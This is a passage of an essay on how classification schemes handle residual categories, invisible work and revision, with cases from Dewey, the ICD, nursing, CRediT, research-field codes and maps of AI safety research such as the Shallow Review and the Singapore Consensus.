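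The early history of AIDS shows how a hasty new class can create another residual category. In the late 1970s, doctors in San Francisco began to see Kaposi's sarcoma in much younger men than the elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European descent in whom they mainly knew the cancer. As Star recounts, one early name for the disease was "gay-related immune deficiency", after the group in which doctors first noticed it. People who caught it from blood transfusions, and health workers who caught it from patients, didn't fit that description, and their cases remained unclassified for several years.

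Star met a homeless man with HIV in San Diego who sold his medicine to people who had no medical care. The statistics counted him as receiving treatment, which put him in a named class that described him wrongly rather than under "other". The size of a residual class therefore doesn't measure everything a scheme misses.

### What an "other" class can reveal

Suppose a map of AI safety covers 1,000 works, and 120 of them (12%) are under "other". An editor reads the 120 and finds that 70 are about one topic, such as people becoming dependent on chatbots. That topic makes up 7% of the field and is more than twice as large as the smallest named class, which has 30 works. If the editor gives the topic its own class, "other" shrinks to 50 works, or 5%.

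The editor could find this out by reading a random sample of 20 works, which would contain 11 or 12 on the hidden topic on average. Someone has to read a sample, because the total of 120 would be the same if the works had nothing in common. The 70 may also be an undercount, because some classifiers will have put works on the topic into the nearest named class.

Counting also fails to show which members of a class matter, as Star illustrates with the official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand. The list reserves "not elsewhere classified" codes for occupations that too few people hold, and 77 of these codes were in use when she wrote. The two countries' research classification has similar codes. Star points out that the prime minister would be a residual case by that rule. Similarly, the first paper to describe a new danger from AI would count as a single work under "other".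 Star sees no simple way to correct this, so an editor reviewing the "other" class has to ask which works matter as well as how many there are.

### Four ways to handle the leftovers

| Design | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| No residual class | Every work in the count has a named class | Classifiers force misfits into the wrong class or leave them out |
| One residual class | The number of misfits is easy to see | It mixes works from every part of the field, and hurried classifiers overuse it |
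| One per branch | It keeps what the classifier did know about the work | Nobody sees the total, or a topic that spans branches |
| A holding class with a fixed review date | Somebody has to look for new topics | It costs staff time, and works have to wait for the review |

Without a residual class, classifiers may put items that are hard to place in vague classes instead. When the ICD's first revision committee met, the American delegates proposed dropping "children's convulsions" because it was poorly defined. The committee refused, because deaths from convulsions would then count as "unknown causes", and too many of those would discredit the statistics. Keeping the vague class made the figures look more certain than they were.

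A residual class for each branch is more accurate and often useful, since an unusual heart disease is still a heart disease. But it can scatter works on the same topic across branches. If the map of 1,000 works had ten branches and its misfits were spread evenly, each branch would have 12 works under "other", about seven of them on the hidden topic. No branch editor who followed Dewey's threshold of twenty would create a class for it, although the field has 70 such works. Adding up the residual classes, as Bertillon did, would at least show how many misfits there are.

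A holding class is probably the best of the four for a field that changes as quickly as AI safety, if somebody is responsible for reviewing it. With yearly reviews, a work would wait six months on average. The class would be much more useful if classifiers noted the reason for each entry. The ICD's editors partly did this by separating "other diseases", which doctors had identified but the list did not name, from "unknown or badly defined diseases". Classifiers should also keep a description of each work. Doctors' records of symptoms made it possible to recognise cases of AIDS years later, even though the class did not exist when the doctors saw the patients.

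### Nursing work that left no record

Invisible work is work that a classification scheme cannot record, even though the recorded work depends on it. Unlike work placed in a residual category, it leaves a reviewer nothing to examine.

Nursing is the standard example of invisible work. Hospitals often included its cost in the price of the room. *Classifying Nursing Work* (Bowker, Star and Spasser) reports that nurses' notes were the first records hospitals destroyed after a patient went home. According to a 1990 textbook on medical records, some hospitals removed the notes from the patient's file, stored them until the time limit for lawsuits had passed, and then destroyed them. Nurses also left gaps in the notes, since many felt that writing took time away from patients.

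A team at the University of Iowa designed the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC) to make this work visible. The original version listed 336 interventions, grouped into 26 classes and six domains. Each intervention has a label, a definition, a set of activities and a short reading list. "Cough enhancement", for example, groups activities that help a patient breathe. The list also includes humour, although it is hard to say when humour counts as treatment.

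The team wanted published research to support each intervention, but nobody publishes research on unrecorded work. One nurse, whose proposal the team had rejected for lack of evidence, planned to write a paper about the intervention and then resubmit the proposal, citing her own paper. The team also left leech therapy out of the first edition, even though there was enough research on it, because it feared that critics would laugh at the whole list.

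Hospitals base planning and pay on their records, so nobody can evaluate or reward work that the records leave out. But once managers can see each task, they can also monitor the nurses and give the "unskilled" tasks to lower-paid staff. The NIC designers tried to limit this by requiring hospitals to use exact, standard labels and definitions for interventions while letting them adapt the activities within each one. This protects nurses' judgment, but two hospitals reporting the same intervention may have done different things.

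Bowker and colleagues admire this compromise but call the drawbacks of visibility "as yet uncertain". They show that nurses and designers feared losing control of the work, but give no figures on how often this happened. They do describe some immediate drawbacks. Nurses at one test site said they had gone from experts to novices. The project's staff suspected that some nurses chose whatever intervention was already on the screen instead of searching for the right one. William Cody accused the designers of excluding the theorists who had first given nursing its academic standing. The designers replied that nursing had outgrown those theories.

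Bowker and colleagues also point out that omissions from a scheme are hard to prove, because the records contain only what the scheme allows. Evidence of a gap has to come from outside those records. Allen's *Making visible the unseen elements of nursing* provides such evidence from a large study of what she calls "organising work", an everyday part of nursing that remains relatively invisible. NIC's first two editions left out administrative care, partly because the designers cared more about presenting nursing as a hands-on clinical profession. NANDA International, which publishes standard terms for nursing diagnoses, argues that without a standard classification nurses' contributions often disappear into free-text notes. It has an interest in promoting such classifications, but the history of destroyed notes supports its argument.

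### CRediT and the work behind a paper

Author lists on scientific papers have a similar problem, since they don't show who wrote the code or looked after the data. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT) lets authors state who did what by choosing from 14 roles. It came into wide use from 2015, and the American National Standards Institute approved it as a standard in 2022 (US National Information Standards Organization [NISO], 2022).

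NISO's *CRediT Taxonomy* (2022) has roles for planning a study (such as conceptualization), doing the research (such as software, data curation and validation), managing it (such as supervision and securing funding) and writing it up. It has no residual class such as "other", so someone who translated the interviews for a paper has to pick whichever role comes closest.

CRediT has been adopted widely but unevenly. *The Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT) at ten* reports that publishers have implemented the roles inconsistently, which makes their use hard to study. Even in library and information science, only nine of 82 journals had actively adopted any list of contributor roles. Some papers in those journals gave only generic roles that implied everyone had contributed equally. According to *Enhancing, understanding and adoption of the contributor roles taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge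 and colleagues, 2026), the committee in charge of CRediT has since written examples of the tasks that belong under each role, presumably because authors were unsure.

The roles add information when authors fill them in. U-CHASS (2026), a research unit at the University of Granada, summarises a study which found that roles and author order together give a fuller picture of who did what. Disciplines differ so much that someone's position in the author list may misrepresent their share of the credit. But the roles will help the people named only if those who hire and fund researchers read them.

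### The replication, the library and the harm study

Neither a residual class nor a list of roles would make all of the eight invented works visible.

The replication fits under mechanistic interpretability in the 2025 taxonomy, so it isn't filed under "other", but nothing distinguishes it from any other interpretability paper. If the second team found that half of the original result was wrong, a count of papers would still record two contributions to interpretability. CRediT has a validation role, but it describes what a person did for a paper, not what kind of paper it is. The replication needs its own term, as it had in the contribution facet of the illustrative scheme.

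The evaluation library had no class in the 2025 taxonomy, so it would go into a residual class, and a review might lead to a class for shared tools. But much of the work on a library happens after its release, when people fix errors and answer users' questions. The software role can credit those who wrote the code for the paper that announced the library. NISO's definition of data curation covers the upkeep of code only where people need the code to interpret research data. Maintenance after release may therefore go unrecorded, although every study that uses the library depends on it. If maintainers recorded their hours, they would face the nurses' dilemma, because a foundation might pay for the hours or might decide that the library needed fewer maintainers.

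The harm study fits in the 2025 taxonomy under either fairness or societal impact. But if a community group found the people to interview and won their trust, none of CRediT's roles describes that work well. A map with a narrower definition of AI safety would leave out the whole study.

### What a narrow definition of safety leaves out

Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* measures what one definition of AI safety excludes. The definition comes from AI companies' own safety policies and concentrates on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and weapons. Silva and Oduro ask whether research under it deals with harm to Black people.

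Silva and Oduro take their theory from the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he stood for all of humanity. They suggest that the definition of safety similarly determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They expected research on racial harm to be absent from the conferences where safety research appears, safety research to rely on measurements of models rather than evidence from people, and researchers to describe racial harm as bias rather than a safety problem. For each expectation, they specified the results that would contradict it.

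A language model first sorted the 69,290 papers and kept 8,374 as ethics or safety papers. A second model, with longer instructions, removed those in which ethics or safety was only a side issue, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. It also recorded each paper's methods, its evidence, any mention of harm to people, and the words used for that harm.

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
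|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

All three expectations held. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, 55% came from three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities, while 77 ethics papers did.

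Some of these differences follow from the definitions. Because the rules send most work on social bias to the ethics class, few papers on race could have ended up under safety. The "harm to people" measure also didn't count catastrophic risk or generic "harmful content", which safety researchers mostly write about. The evidence on vocabulary is stronger, because the model coded it separately from the class. Only 3 of the 254 papers on race described the harm even partly in safety terms. That supports the third expectation but doesn't explain it. Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, but the same figures would appear if authors used the words that their usual conferences expect.

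The labels are fairly reliable. A model from another company repeated the coding on a sample, and its agreement with the original labels (Cohen's kappa) was 0.89 on which papers to keep in the first stage, 0.70 on mentions of harm and 0.91 on naming Black communities. Agreement was only 0.46 on whether ethics or safety was a main aim of the paper. One of the researchers judged 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the original labels in 96 of them. The original labels missed some papers whose abstracts referred to Black people indirectly, for example as "dark-skinned patients".

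Even this careful codebook has gaps. It lists eleven types of method but none for replication, so the invented replication would again look like an ordinary interpretability paper. The corpus excludes conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where the misuse benchmark or the evaluation library might well appear. The harm study would probably count as ethics.

There is still a good case for the narrow definition. Company policies mostly name the same few dangers as triggers for action, although Silva and Oduro found two exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere, whose policies also cover discrimination. Anyone who wants to know how much research bears on those triggers needs a class that matches them. A broad class would also count ordinary improvements in reliability as progress on safety. For papers in both studies, Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who used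 a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety, only 27% were safety papers under the narrow definition, while 31% were about reliability or explanation and 32% were general machine learning. The broad count would hide how few papers address the dangers that companies say they fear most, such as biological weapons.

The narrow definition also puts harm to people in ethics, a named class with nearly twice as many papers as safety, rather than in a residual class. Silva and Oduro worry that readers will take their findings as a reason to absorb research on race into safety on safety's existing terms.

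But a separate class does not help if decision-makers read only the safety class. They would miss the same evidence that the engineer in the first section missed when she was looking for the side effects of alignment training. A map-maker can keep the narrow class for counting, rename it to state its limits, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI", and list in both classes any papers like the ones she missed.

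## Revising a scheme, and why revision becomes costly

An editor can rename a class or give a hidden topic its own class in a few minutes. But once people have filed thousands of works under a scheme, each change affects those works, the staff who filed them and anyone who compares totals from different years. Librarians have argued since the 1880s about how much change is worth that trouble.

### Stable numbers or current knowledge

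Melvil Dewey designed his numbers to save libraries work. He had visited more than 50 libraries and found that nearly all of them numbered books by room, tier and shelf, so staff had to renumber books whenever they rearranged them. A Dewey number refers to a book's subject instead, so the book can keep its number when it moves, as long as the number's meaning doesn't change. Hjørland reports that from the second edition (1885) Dewey defended the "integrity of numbers", the principle that editors could add numbers but should avoid changing the meaning of existing ones.

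The competing principle is keeping pace with knowledge. Smith (1960), in *Dewey Decimal Classification and Relative Index (Book Review)*, wrote that classifiers had recognised the "basic conflict" between the two from the beginning. Dewey compared a classification to a set of pigeonholes for papers, and thought a man who regrouped his pigeonholes every few years would seem a little unbalanced. Benjamin Custer, who edited the 16th to 19th editions, replied that the numbers of an unchanging scheme would become mere addresses. A library that wanted only addresses could just as well shelve its books by author or size.

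Dewey's argument holds for a librarian fetching a book by its number, but not for a reader who browses and relies on neighbouring books being related. Ornithologists, for example, have recently reclassified birds, and amateur birdwatchers already use checklists based on the new arrangement. Hjørland expects them to be frustrated by a library that uses an older one.

Today Dewey's editors prioritize keeping pace with knowledge, though they still weigh the integrity of numbers in every revision. OCLC issues updates every quarter, according to its *Discussion papers*. But the editors don't revise all subjects at the same time, so some parts are always older than others.

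### Five kinds of change

The consequences of a revision depend on what kind of change the editors make. The examples below are invented.

| Change | Example in a map of AI safety | What happens to old records |
|---|---|---|
| Add a class | Chatbot dependence gets its own class | Earlier works on the topic stay in other classes until someone finds them |
| Split a class | Evaluations become "capabilities" and "behaviour" | Someone has to look at every record in the old class |
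| Merge classes | Scheming and deception become one class | Software can convert the records, but nobody can separate them again without the old codes |
| Move a class | Monitoring goes from one branch to another | Software can convert the records, but the totals for both branches change |
| Redo the top division | The main branches follow method instead of purpose | Every record may need a new place |

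Moving a class causes a further problem if the editors reuse its old number, because a book that still carries the number then appears to be about the new subject. Dewey's editors used to leave a vacated number empty for 25 years, by which time most libraries would presumably have dealt with the old books. Cockshutt read many reviews of the 17th edition (1965) and concluded in *Dewey Today* that the critics accepted the principle of keeping pace with knowledge but objected to moving topics and to reusing numbers before the 25 years were up.

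Even a modest revision can be complicated. In one OCLC table of topics moved for an abridged edition, the topics that left 155.6 (the psychology of adults) went to at least four other numbers. Some topics moved from databases to artificial intelligence, and others moved the opposite way. The table marks some topics only as "scattered" because they went to too many numbers to list.

The Mathematics Subject Classification, which the two main databases of mathematical papers share, changes about once a decade. In 2020 its editors kept all 63 top-level subjects and changed only the levels below them. They gave deep learning its own code, 68T07, and replaced the code for knots, 57M25, with a group of new codes starting with 57K10. Anyone looking for papers on knots from before and after the change needs both the old and new codes, unless the databases recode the old papers.

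*Standard Dewey Classification*, a review from the time, describes the 15th edition of the Dewey Decimal Classification (1951) as a complete revision in which the editors rewrote every schedule (the list of numbers for a subject). They wanted an evenly detailed scheme for small and medium-sized libraries, so they cut the number of entries from more than 31,000 to about 4,600. The publisher had to issue a revised version the following year, and so many librarians switched to the Library of Congress scheme that people spoke of a "flight from Dewey". The 16th edition (1958) went back up to nearly 18,000 entries.

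This is better evidence against cutting a scheme than against rewriting it, because a library with a detailed collection would have lost many of the numbers it relied on, however good the new ones were. Custer continued to rewrite schedules, but one subject at a time. His "phoenix schedules" replaced the whole list of numbers for an outdated subject and left the rest of the scheme alone, so libraries could handle the changes gradually. The publisher sometimes printed a proposed schedule in advance, as it did for music in *DDC, Dewey decimal classification* (1980).

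### Correspondence tables

A correspondence table matches each class in an old scheme to the class or classes in the new one that take over its contents. If each old class has a single successor, software can convert the records without anyone reading them. If a class has two successors, the table limits each record to those two classes but doesn't show which one it belongs in.

If a class of 10,000 papers splits in two and 70% of them belong in the first new class, software that moves every paper to the larger class will misfile 3,000. Reading all 10,000 at three minutes each would take 500 hours. Someone who needs only the totals can read a random sample of 200 papers in ten hours, estimate the shares, and divide the old total accordingly. The estimate will usually be within about six or seven percentage points of the true share, but it won't help a reader find a particular paper.

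A table that converts old classes to new ones may also fail in reverse. If two classes merge, every old record has an obvious new class, but a new record in the merged class could belong to either old one. An organisation that wants to extend its old statistics therefore has to classify new records under both schemes for a while.

### How Dimensions changed its codes

Dimensions, a commercial database of research articles, grants, patents and other documents, classifies its records by the fields of research that Australia and New Zealand use in their official statistics. When the two countries revised their 2008 list of fields in 2020, Digital Science, the company behind Dimensions, had to move its records to the new codes. *Recategorising research* (Porter, Hawizy and Hook, 2022), written by three of the company's employees, describes the move.

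The list has three levels. Two-digit codes stand for broad divisions such as biomedical and clinical sciences, four-digit codes for groups such as cardiovascular medicine and haematology, and six-digit codes for single fields such as haematology. Dimensions uses software to assign codes from the first two levels.

An official correspondence table gave direct successors for 80% of the 2008 codes. The rest of the change consisted of new codes, splits and mergers, and nobody had yet classified any documents under the new codes, so the software had no examples to learn from. The team decided to build a new training set for all the codes and use the 80% to test its method. It worked as follows:

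1. The team started with about 60,000 grants that Australian funders had classified by hand under the 2008 codes. It copied each grant's code to the papers that acknowledged the grant. This produced almost 440,000 pairs of a paper and a code.
2. It added papers from journals whose titles contain the name of a field. For medical microbiology, Dimensions lists 19 such journals.
3. Two Australian universities contributed their own hand-classified records, which added more than 130,000 pairs.
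4. The team converted the 2008 codes to 2020 codes using the correspondence table and clusters of papers that cite one another. This classified another 4.7 million publications.
5. For 42 groups and 81 fields that none of this had settled, people wrote search terms for titles and abstracts, which added 330,000 pairs.

The first step assumes that a paper belongs to the same field as the grant that paid for it, which is often false. The team therefore checked each pair of a paper and its grant's field code, and discarded the pair if the paper's cluster contained no more than 1% of the papers that Dimensions had already classified under that code. For example, a heart research grant might pay for a paper on statistical methods. If the statistics cluster contained no more than 1% of heart papers, the paper would not become a training example for heart research.

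The clusters also helped with codes that had split. For example, an old psychology code might have a clinical and a non-clinical successor. If the psychology papers in a cluster that have detailed six-digit codes all belong with the clinical successor, software can assign the cluster's other psychology papers to it too. One old code can therefore have different successors in different clusters.

Specialists in the codes then reviewed the problem areas, and a third university compared the results with its own data. The share of journal articles with at least one code rose from 77.5% under the old system to 80.7% under the new one. For grants it rose from 64.9% to 67.8%, and for clinical trials from 85.7% to 99.5%.

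These figures measure how many documents have a code, including any with the wrong code. Porter and colleagues give no detailed analysis of precision and recall. They treat the steadier share of articles classified each year as a sign of reliability, but software could also misclassify a steady share.

Many records changed field, including some from fields that kept their names:

| 2008 division | Main 2020 divisions of its articles |
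|---|---|
| Mathematical sciences | Mathematical sciences 54%; physical sciences 15%; engineering 14% |
| Medical and health sciences | Biomedical and clinical sciences 64%; health sciences 18%; biological sciences 5% |
| Psychology and cognitive sciences | Psychology 40%; biomedical and clinical sciences 22%; health sciences 10% |
| Technology | Engineering 44%; information and computing sciences 22%; physical sciences 10% |

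Nearly half of the articles in the mathematics division left it, although the division still exists. Porter and colleagues attribute most such movement to better software and some to changes in the fields over a decade. They did not separate these effects, so a university whose mathematics output fell after the change couldn't tell how much of the fall came from the new codes. Training the software on the same improved examples under both sets of codes would have made each effect clearer.

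The method had other faults. Every paper in the early training set had only one code, so the software learned to give each document only one. The team had also chosen roughly equal numbers of examples for each field, which led the software to treat all fields as the same size. It then put papers in the wrong field because the right one already had more than an equal share. The team corrected both problems. The old software's classifications also influenced which examples would train its replacement, and the team could not fully remove that influence.

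The new codes for Indigenous research are missing because the team found too few examples to train the software. The National Library of Medicine had the same difficulty with new headings. Software can convert the established parts of a scheme much more easily than it can apply the classes that prompted the revision.

Despite these faults, the exercise had one large advantage over reshelving books, because the software could apply the 2020 codes to older documents as well as new ones. People can therefore follow a field from the 1990s to the present without a break in 2020.

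### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when people keep a scheme, whatever its merits, because switching is too difficult. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how increasing returns, in which each new user of a technology makes it more attractive to the next, can lead to lock-in.

Suppose a library is choosing between two classification schemes. Scheme A is worth 10 points to it, and scheme B, which is better designed, is worth 12. Each thousand other libraries that use a scheme add one point to its value, because libraries with the same scheme can share catalogue records and trained staff. If A has 3,000 more users than B, A is worth one point more overall, so the library picks A. That choice adds to A's lead when the next library decides, so B can lose simply because A started earlier.

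Dewey's history fits this account well, because the Library of Congress supplies ready-made Dewey numbers for about two-thirds of the books it catalogues. Designers of a new scheme can't offer this, and Hjørland thinks they face almost insurmountable obstacles. He adds that libraries typically adopt a scheme like Dewey without examining its quality.

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star call a related problem the inertia of the installed base. People usually build a new system on existing equipment, records and habits, so it inherits the limits of the old one, as when engineers lay optical fibres along old railway lines.

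For example, Digital Science chose the 2008 codes for Dimensions largely because its other products already used them. The teams behind those products had chosen the codes because of their experience in Australia. As a result, universities in many countries now describe their work with a list whose level of detail follows a survey of research in Australia and New Zealand.

Change is still possible after lock-in. Librarians left Dewey after 1951, and from 2007 some public libraries replaced it with the subject categories that bookshops use. The American Physical Society could drop PACS because it controlled its own journals. A library can also be committed to a scheme without being committed to one version of it. Libraries that import ready-made Dewey records get the latest numbers automatically, and it may be more work for them to keep assigning the old numbers to new books.

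### What it costs to wait

The time needed to reclassify a database by hand grows with the number of records. At three minutes each, 200,000 records would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of work for one person at 1,600 hours a year.

If the database grows by 20% a year, it will have 200,000 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 415,000 records after four years. The same revision will then take about 20,700 hours, or 13 years of one person's work. Each year of delay adds a fifth to the hours needed, and readers have to use the old classes in the meantime.

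Revising one part of the scheme each year takes less work, provided that most classes don't change. Suppose the editors start now and revise a fifth of the records in each of five successive years. The work takes 2,000 hours in the first year, 2,400 in the second, 2,880 in the third, 3,456 in the fourth and 4,147 in the fifth, for a total of about 14,900 hours. They save more than a quarter of the 20,700 hours because they reclassify most records while the database is smaller. This only works if the parts can change separately, and a new top division usually affects all of them.

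Software reduces these figures greatly, and in Dimensions it has assigned the 2020 codes to more than 84 million journal articles. But someone still has to find training examples, check doubtful codes and persuade other organisations to change. Porter and colleagues point out that a new classification requires changes in infrastructure, culture and habits of thought as well as new definitions. The effort depends more on how many organisations use a scheme than on how many records it covers.

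### When one party pays and another benefits

A revision can be worthwhile overall and still not happen. Suppose the 200,000 records belong to 100 databases with 2,000 records each. Reclassifying them would take the staff of each database 100 hours, or 10,000 hours in total, and would save researchers 15,000 hours of searching. Each database manager has a reason to refuse, because only the researchers would save time. The first database to switch would also become harder to search together with the other 99, so even a willing manager may wait for the others.

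A revision can create work for people other than those who decide on it. After the 17th edition of Dewey, the Library of Congress and commercial cataloguing services planned to use the new numbers on the records they supplied. Local libraries then had to relabel and reshelve their older books or keep books on one subject in two places. Cockshutt thinks dread of this work, more than theoretical disagreement, explains the edition's hostile reviews.

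One remedy is to give those who bear the cost of a revision a say in the decision. Dewey's editors send proposed changes to a committee of ten, whose members come from national, public, school and academic libraries, among others, according to OCLC. When Cockshutt described the committee in the 1970s, it had four administrators, three cataloguers and three teachers of librarianship, and she counted at most three of them as theorists. Such a committee is likely to notice the cost of a revision, but the one she described had no members representing readers, who benefit most from an up-to-date scheme.

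The publisher of a scheme could also take on more of the work of revision by supplying converted records along with the new classes. The Library of Congress did something similar in 1967, when it began marking where long Dewey numbers could safely be shortened, because many libraries were cutting them at the wrong point. Having to do more of the work would also discourage the publisher from making needless changes.

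### Two maps of AI safety that changed

The makers of AI safety maps still do most of the work of revising them, and they have made large changes quickly. The Shallow Review's *Methodology* page describes a tree whose smallest units are research agendas, each covering several papers and often several organisations. An agenda may have a common method or aim, or just a leader with followers. People and works can appear in more than one place in the tree, so the invented probe could be listed under both deception and interpretability, though the branch totals would then add up to more than the number of works.

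In 2025 the team replaced the main division of the tree. The 2024 division, "control" versus "understanding", sorted work by purpose. The new one, "black-box" versus "white-box", sorts it by whether researchers work from a model's inputs and outputs or look inside it. The probe is now easier to place, because it serves both of the old purposes but clearly looks inside the model. The shutdown proof fits neither new category, because it involves no existing model. The team also gave evaluations their own top-level section because they had become so numerous.

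The team tried to create a new arrangement by automated clustering, but thought the result was not very good. People divided about 70 agendas among themselves and split or merged many of them as they worked. The agendas are now defined less by who leads them and more by the type of solution they propose. The team says the arrangement is specific to 2025 and will need to change again.

This is a reasonable policy for a yearly guide, but it makes it hard to compare years. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The team thinks the field is growing by only about 20% a year and says it also searched harder. The tree also changed, so branch sizes in 2025 can't be compared directly with those in 2024. *Methodology* lists the major changes but does not include a table matching the 2024 agendas to the 2025 ones.

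Two other features preserve some continuity. The review keeps a "Graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive, so readers can tell that a line of research has stopped and wasn't just left out. The team also asked researchers about most of the agendas with no public output that year before moving them to the end. The review labels each agenda with its general approach, its degree of optimism, and the alignment problems it might help solve, which come from a separate list. These labels work like facets, and the team could keep them the next time it redraws the tree.

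The Singapore Consensus changed in a more limited way. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) had three areas: risk assessment, development and control. Its writers said that their definitions only specified how they used the terms, and did not claim that these were better than other definitions. The 2026 edition has a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for AI failures and misuse. A partial correspondence table looks like this:

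| 2025 heading | 2026 heading | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Audit techniques and benchmarks; dangerous capability and propensity assessment | System evaluations | Merged |
| AI ecosystem monitoring, under control | AI ecosystem monitoring, under societal resilience | Moved |
| Societal resilience research, under control | Societal resilience | Raised to the top level |
| No separate heading | Infrastructure and institutions for AI agents | Added |

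The organisers explained that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. But resilience was already in the 2025 edition, so the new top-level heading mainly reflects the topic's greater importance. It also corrects the odd placement of resilience under control, which the 2025 edition explained as managing a system's behaviour. Preparing a hospital for a cyberattack does not manage an AI system's behaviour, so the old placement broke the Dewey Decimal Classification's rule that what is true of a class is true of its parts.

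Suppose a foundation filed ten grants under control in 2025, including three for ecosystem monitoring and two for resilience. Under the 2026 headings, five of those grants would fall under control and five under societal resilience. Anyone who compared the two control totals would think the foundation had halved its work on control, although no grant had changed.

The 2026 edition also lists its priorities by policy area, such as cyber misuse and child safety, and refers readers to the relevant numbered sections. Like Dewey's alphabetical index, this list brings together topics that the main arrangement scatters. It also makes renumbering more work, since the organisers will have to update every affected reference if they move a section.

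### Fixing classes early or late

One argument for settling on a scheme early is that it takes little work. Reclassifying the Shallow Review's 800 links at three minutes each would take 40 hours, one person's working week. An early scheme also makes figures comparable sooner and gives software time to accumulate examples. If everyone waits, each organisation will build its own list, and somebody will later have to write correspondence tables between the lists.

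The case for waiting is that early classes are often wrong, as the first name for AIDS was. In AI safety, the main kind of work changed between 2020 and 2025, and one of the best-known maps changed its main division within a year. If increasing returns apply here too, a poor early scheme could also become the standard just because it came first, especially if a large funder or database adopted it.

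These arguments are stronger for some parts of a scheme than for others. The top division is the most likely to change and the most disruptive to redo, which is a good reason to leave it open while few organisations depend on it. Descriptions of individual works are safer to settle early, because a note that a paper uses proofs or repeats an earlier experiment stays useful whichever branch the paper ends up in. Hjørland's objection to facets still holds, since terms such as "deception" depend on theories that may not last. But an editor who has kept the old terms and the date of each classification can at least translate those terms later.

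Keeping the top level open also depends on how other people use the map, which its makers may not control. Dewey's first edition was an anonymous 44-page pamphlet. By 1996 more than 200,000 libraries were using the scheme, and its editors had to consider all of them before moving a number.

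## How national research classifications take in new fields

Governments classify research to find out how much money and labour their countries put into each subject. Statisticians want the classes to stay stable and researchers want them kept current, a conflict that Dewey's editors also face. Australia and New Zealand tried to satisfy both groups in a review between 2018 and 2020, which produced the field codes that Dimensions later adopted.

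### What governments use the codes for

The Australian and New Zealand Standard Research Classification (ANZSRC) consists of three lists. "Fields of research" sorts projects by methodology, and "socio-economic objectives" sorts them by purpose. "Type of activity" separates pure basic research, strategic basic research, applied research and experimental development. Each project has a place in all three lists, so they work together like facets, although the first two are also enumerative hierarchies.

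The Australian Research Council (2020), one of the four agencies behind the review, says the scheme's main purpose is national statistics. The statistical offices of Australia and New Zealand use it in their surveys of research spending. But the council also uses the field codes when it awards grants, and in New Zealand the Health Research Council, the Royal Society and a ministry use them to support funding decisions.

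The codes also affect how the Australian government judges universities. Its evaluation exercise, Excellence in Research for Australia, ran in 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2018. A *Consultation Paper* explains that the exercise assessed each university separately in each discipline, defined by a two-digit or four-digit field code. Assessors relied on peer review in some disciplines and on citations in others, so a paper's code could determine how they judged it.

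The agencies asked people to base their comments on the draft codes on research practice and the codes' many uses, rather than on any single use, such as the effect on grant assessment. The request was reasonable, but universities and disciplines had an interest in where the boundaries fell.

### How the OECD added biotechnology and nanotechnology

Comparing research statistics across countries requires a common list of fields. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes one in the Frascati Manual, its guide to research statistics. The list has six broad fields: natural sciences, engineering and technology, medical sciences, agricultural sciences, social sciences and humanities. Statistics Finland bases its national classification on this list. The divisions in the 2008 Australian and New Zealand codes were also matched to it as far as possible, and the Australian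 statistical office published a table showing how the two correspond.

The OECD's *Classification and distribution by Fields of Research and Development (FORD)* gives four criteria for putting two projects in the same field: the knowledge they draw on, the things they study, the methods and professions involved, and the area of application. The manual does not rank these four principles of division. It defines the medical and agricultural sciences by their applications, so a chemist who designs a drug could count under chemistry for her methods or under medicine for her purpose.

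Such a system changes slowly, and the last major change to the list took seven years. In 2000 the OECD's working party of national experts concluded that the list needed a review, and in 2002 it set up a task force with members from Australia, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, the European Union's statistical office and UNESCO. The experts thought the list lagged behind information technology, biotechnology and nanotechnology. They discussed one draft in 2004 and another in 2005, and the OECD published the *Revised Field of Science and Technology (FOS) Classification in the Frascati Manual* in 2007.

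The working party kept the six broad fields, because changing them would have broken the series of figures that countries had already reported. New subjects could therefore enter only at the second level, which now has 42 fields. Nanotechnology got its own field there, under engineering. Biotechnology was harder to place, so the working party consulted a separate group of specialists in biotechnology statistics and, on their advice, created four fields, two under engineering, one under medicine and one under agriculture. Each broad field also gained a residual category for subjects that had not yet appeared.

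The OECD called the result a compromise between different viewpoints. It kept the number of fields low partly because each extra field makes more work for the statistical offices that collect the data. Anyone who wants a new field added to the list therefore has to persuade government statisticians, who have reasons to refuse that are unrelated to the quality of the research.

### How the Australian and New Zealand review weighed the evidence

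The Australian and New Zealand agencies consulted researchers much more widely. They announced their review in June 2018 and published a discussion paper in February 2019, which drew 237 submissions with more than 2,500 suggested changes. A draft in November 2019 drew another 238 submissions, with more than 3,500 comments on particular codes. The final version appeared on 30 June 2020.

| Edition | Divisions (two digits) | Groups (four digits) | Fields (six digits) |
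|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, Australia only | 24 | 139 | 898 |
| 2008 | 22 | 157 | 1,238 |
| 2020 | 23 | 213 | 1,967 |

The number of fields grew by 59% between 2008 and 2020, while the number of lowest-level socio-economic objectives fell from 847 to 840. One likely reason is that most disciplines have an association that can ask for more codes, while few organisations represent a research purpose.

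The agencies accepted a suggestion without further analysis if nobody opposed it or a strong majority supported it, if it was simple, and if it fitted the principles of the review. For the rest, their advisers ranked the kinds of evidence to consider, from most to least important:

1. The views of bodies that represent experts, such as academies, royal societies and councils of deans.
2. Signs of a community of practice, such as research groups, institutes, associations or conferences devoted to the topic.
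3. The effect on the rest of the structure.
4. Agreement with international practices and standards.
5. Evidence that expertise lines up with the proposed class.
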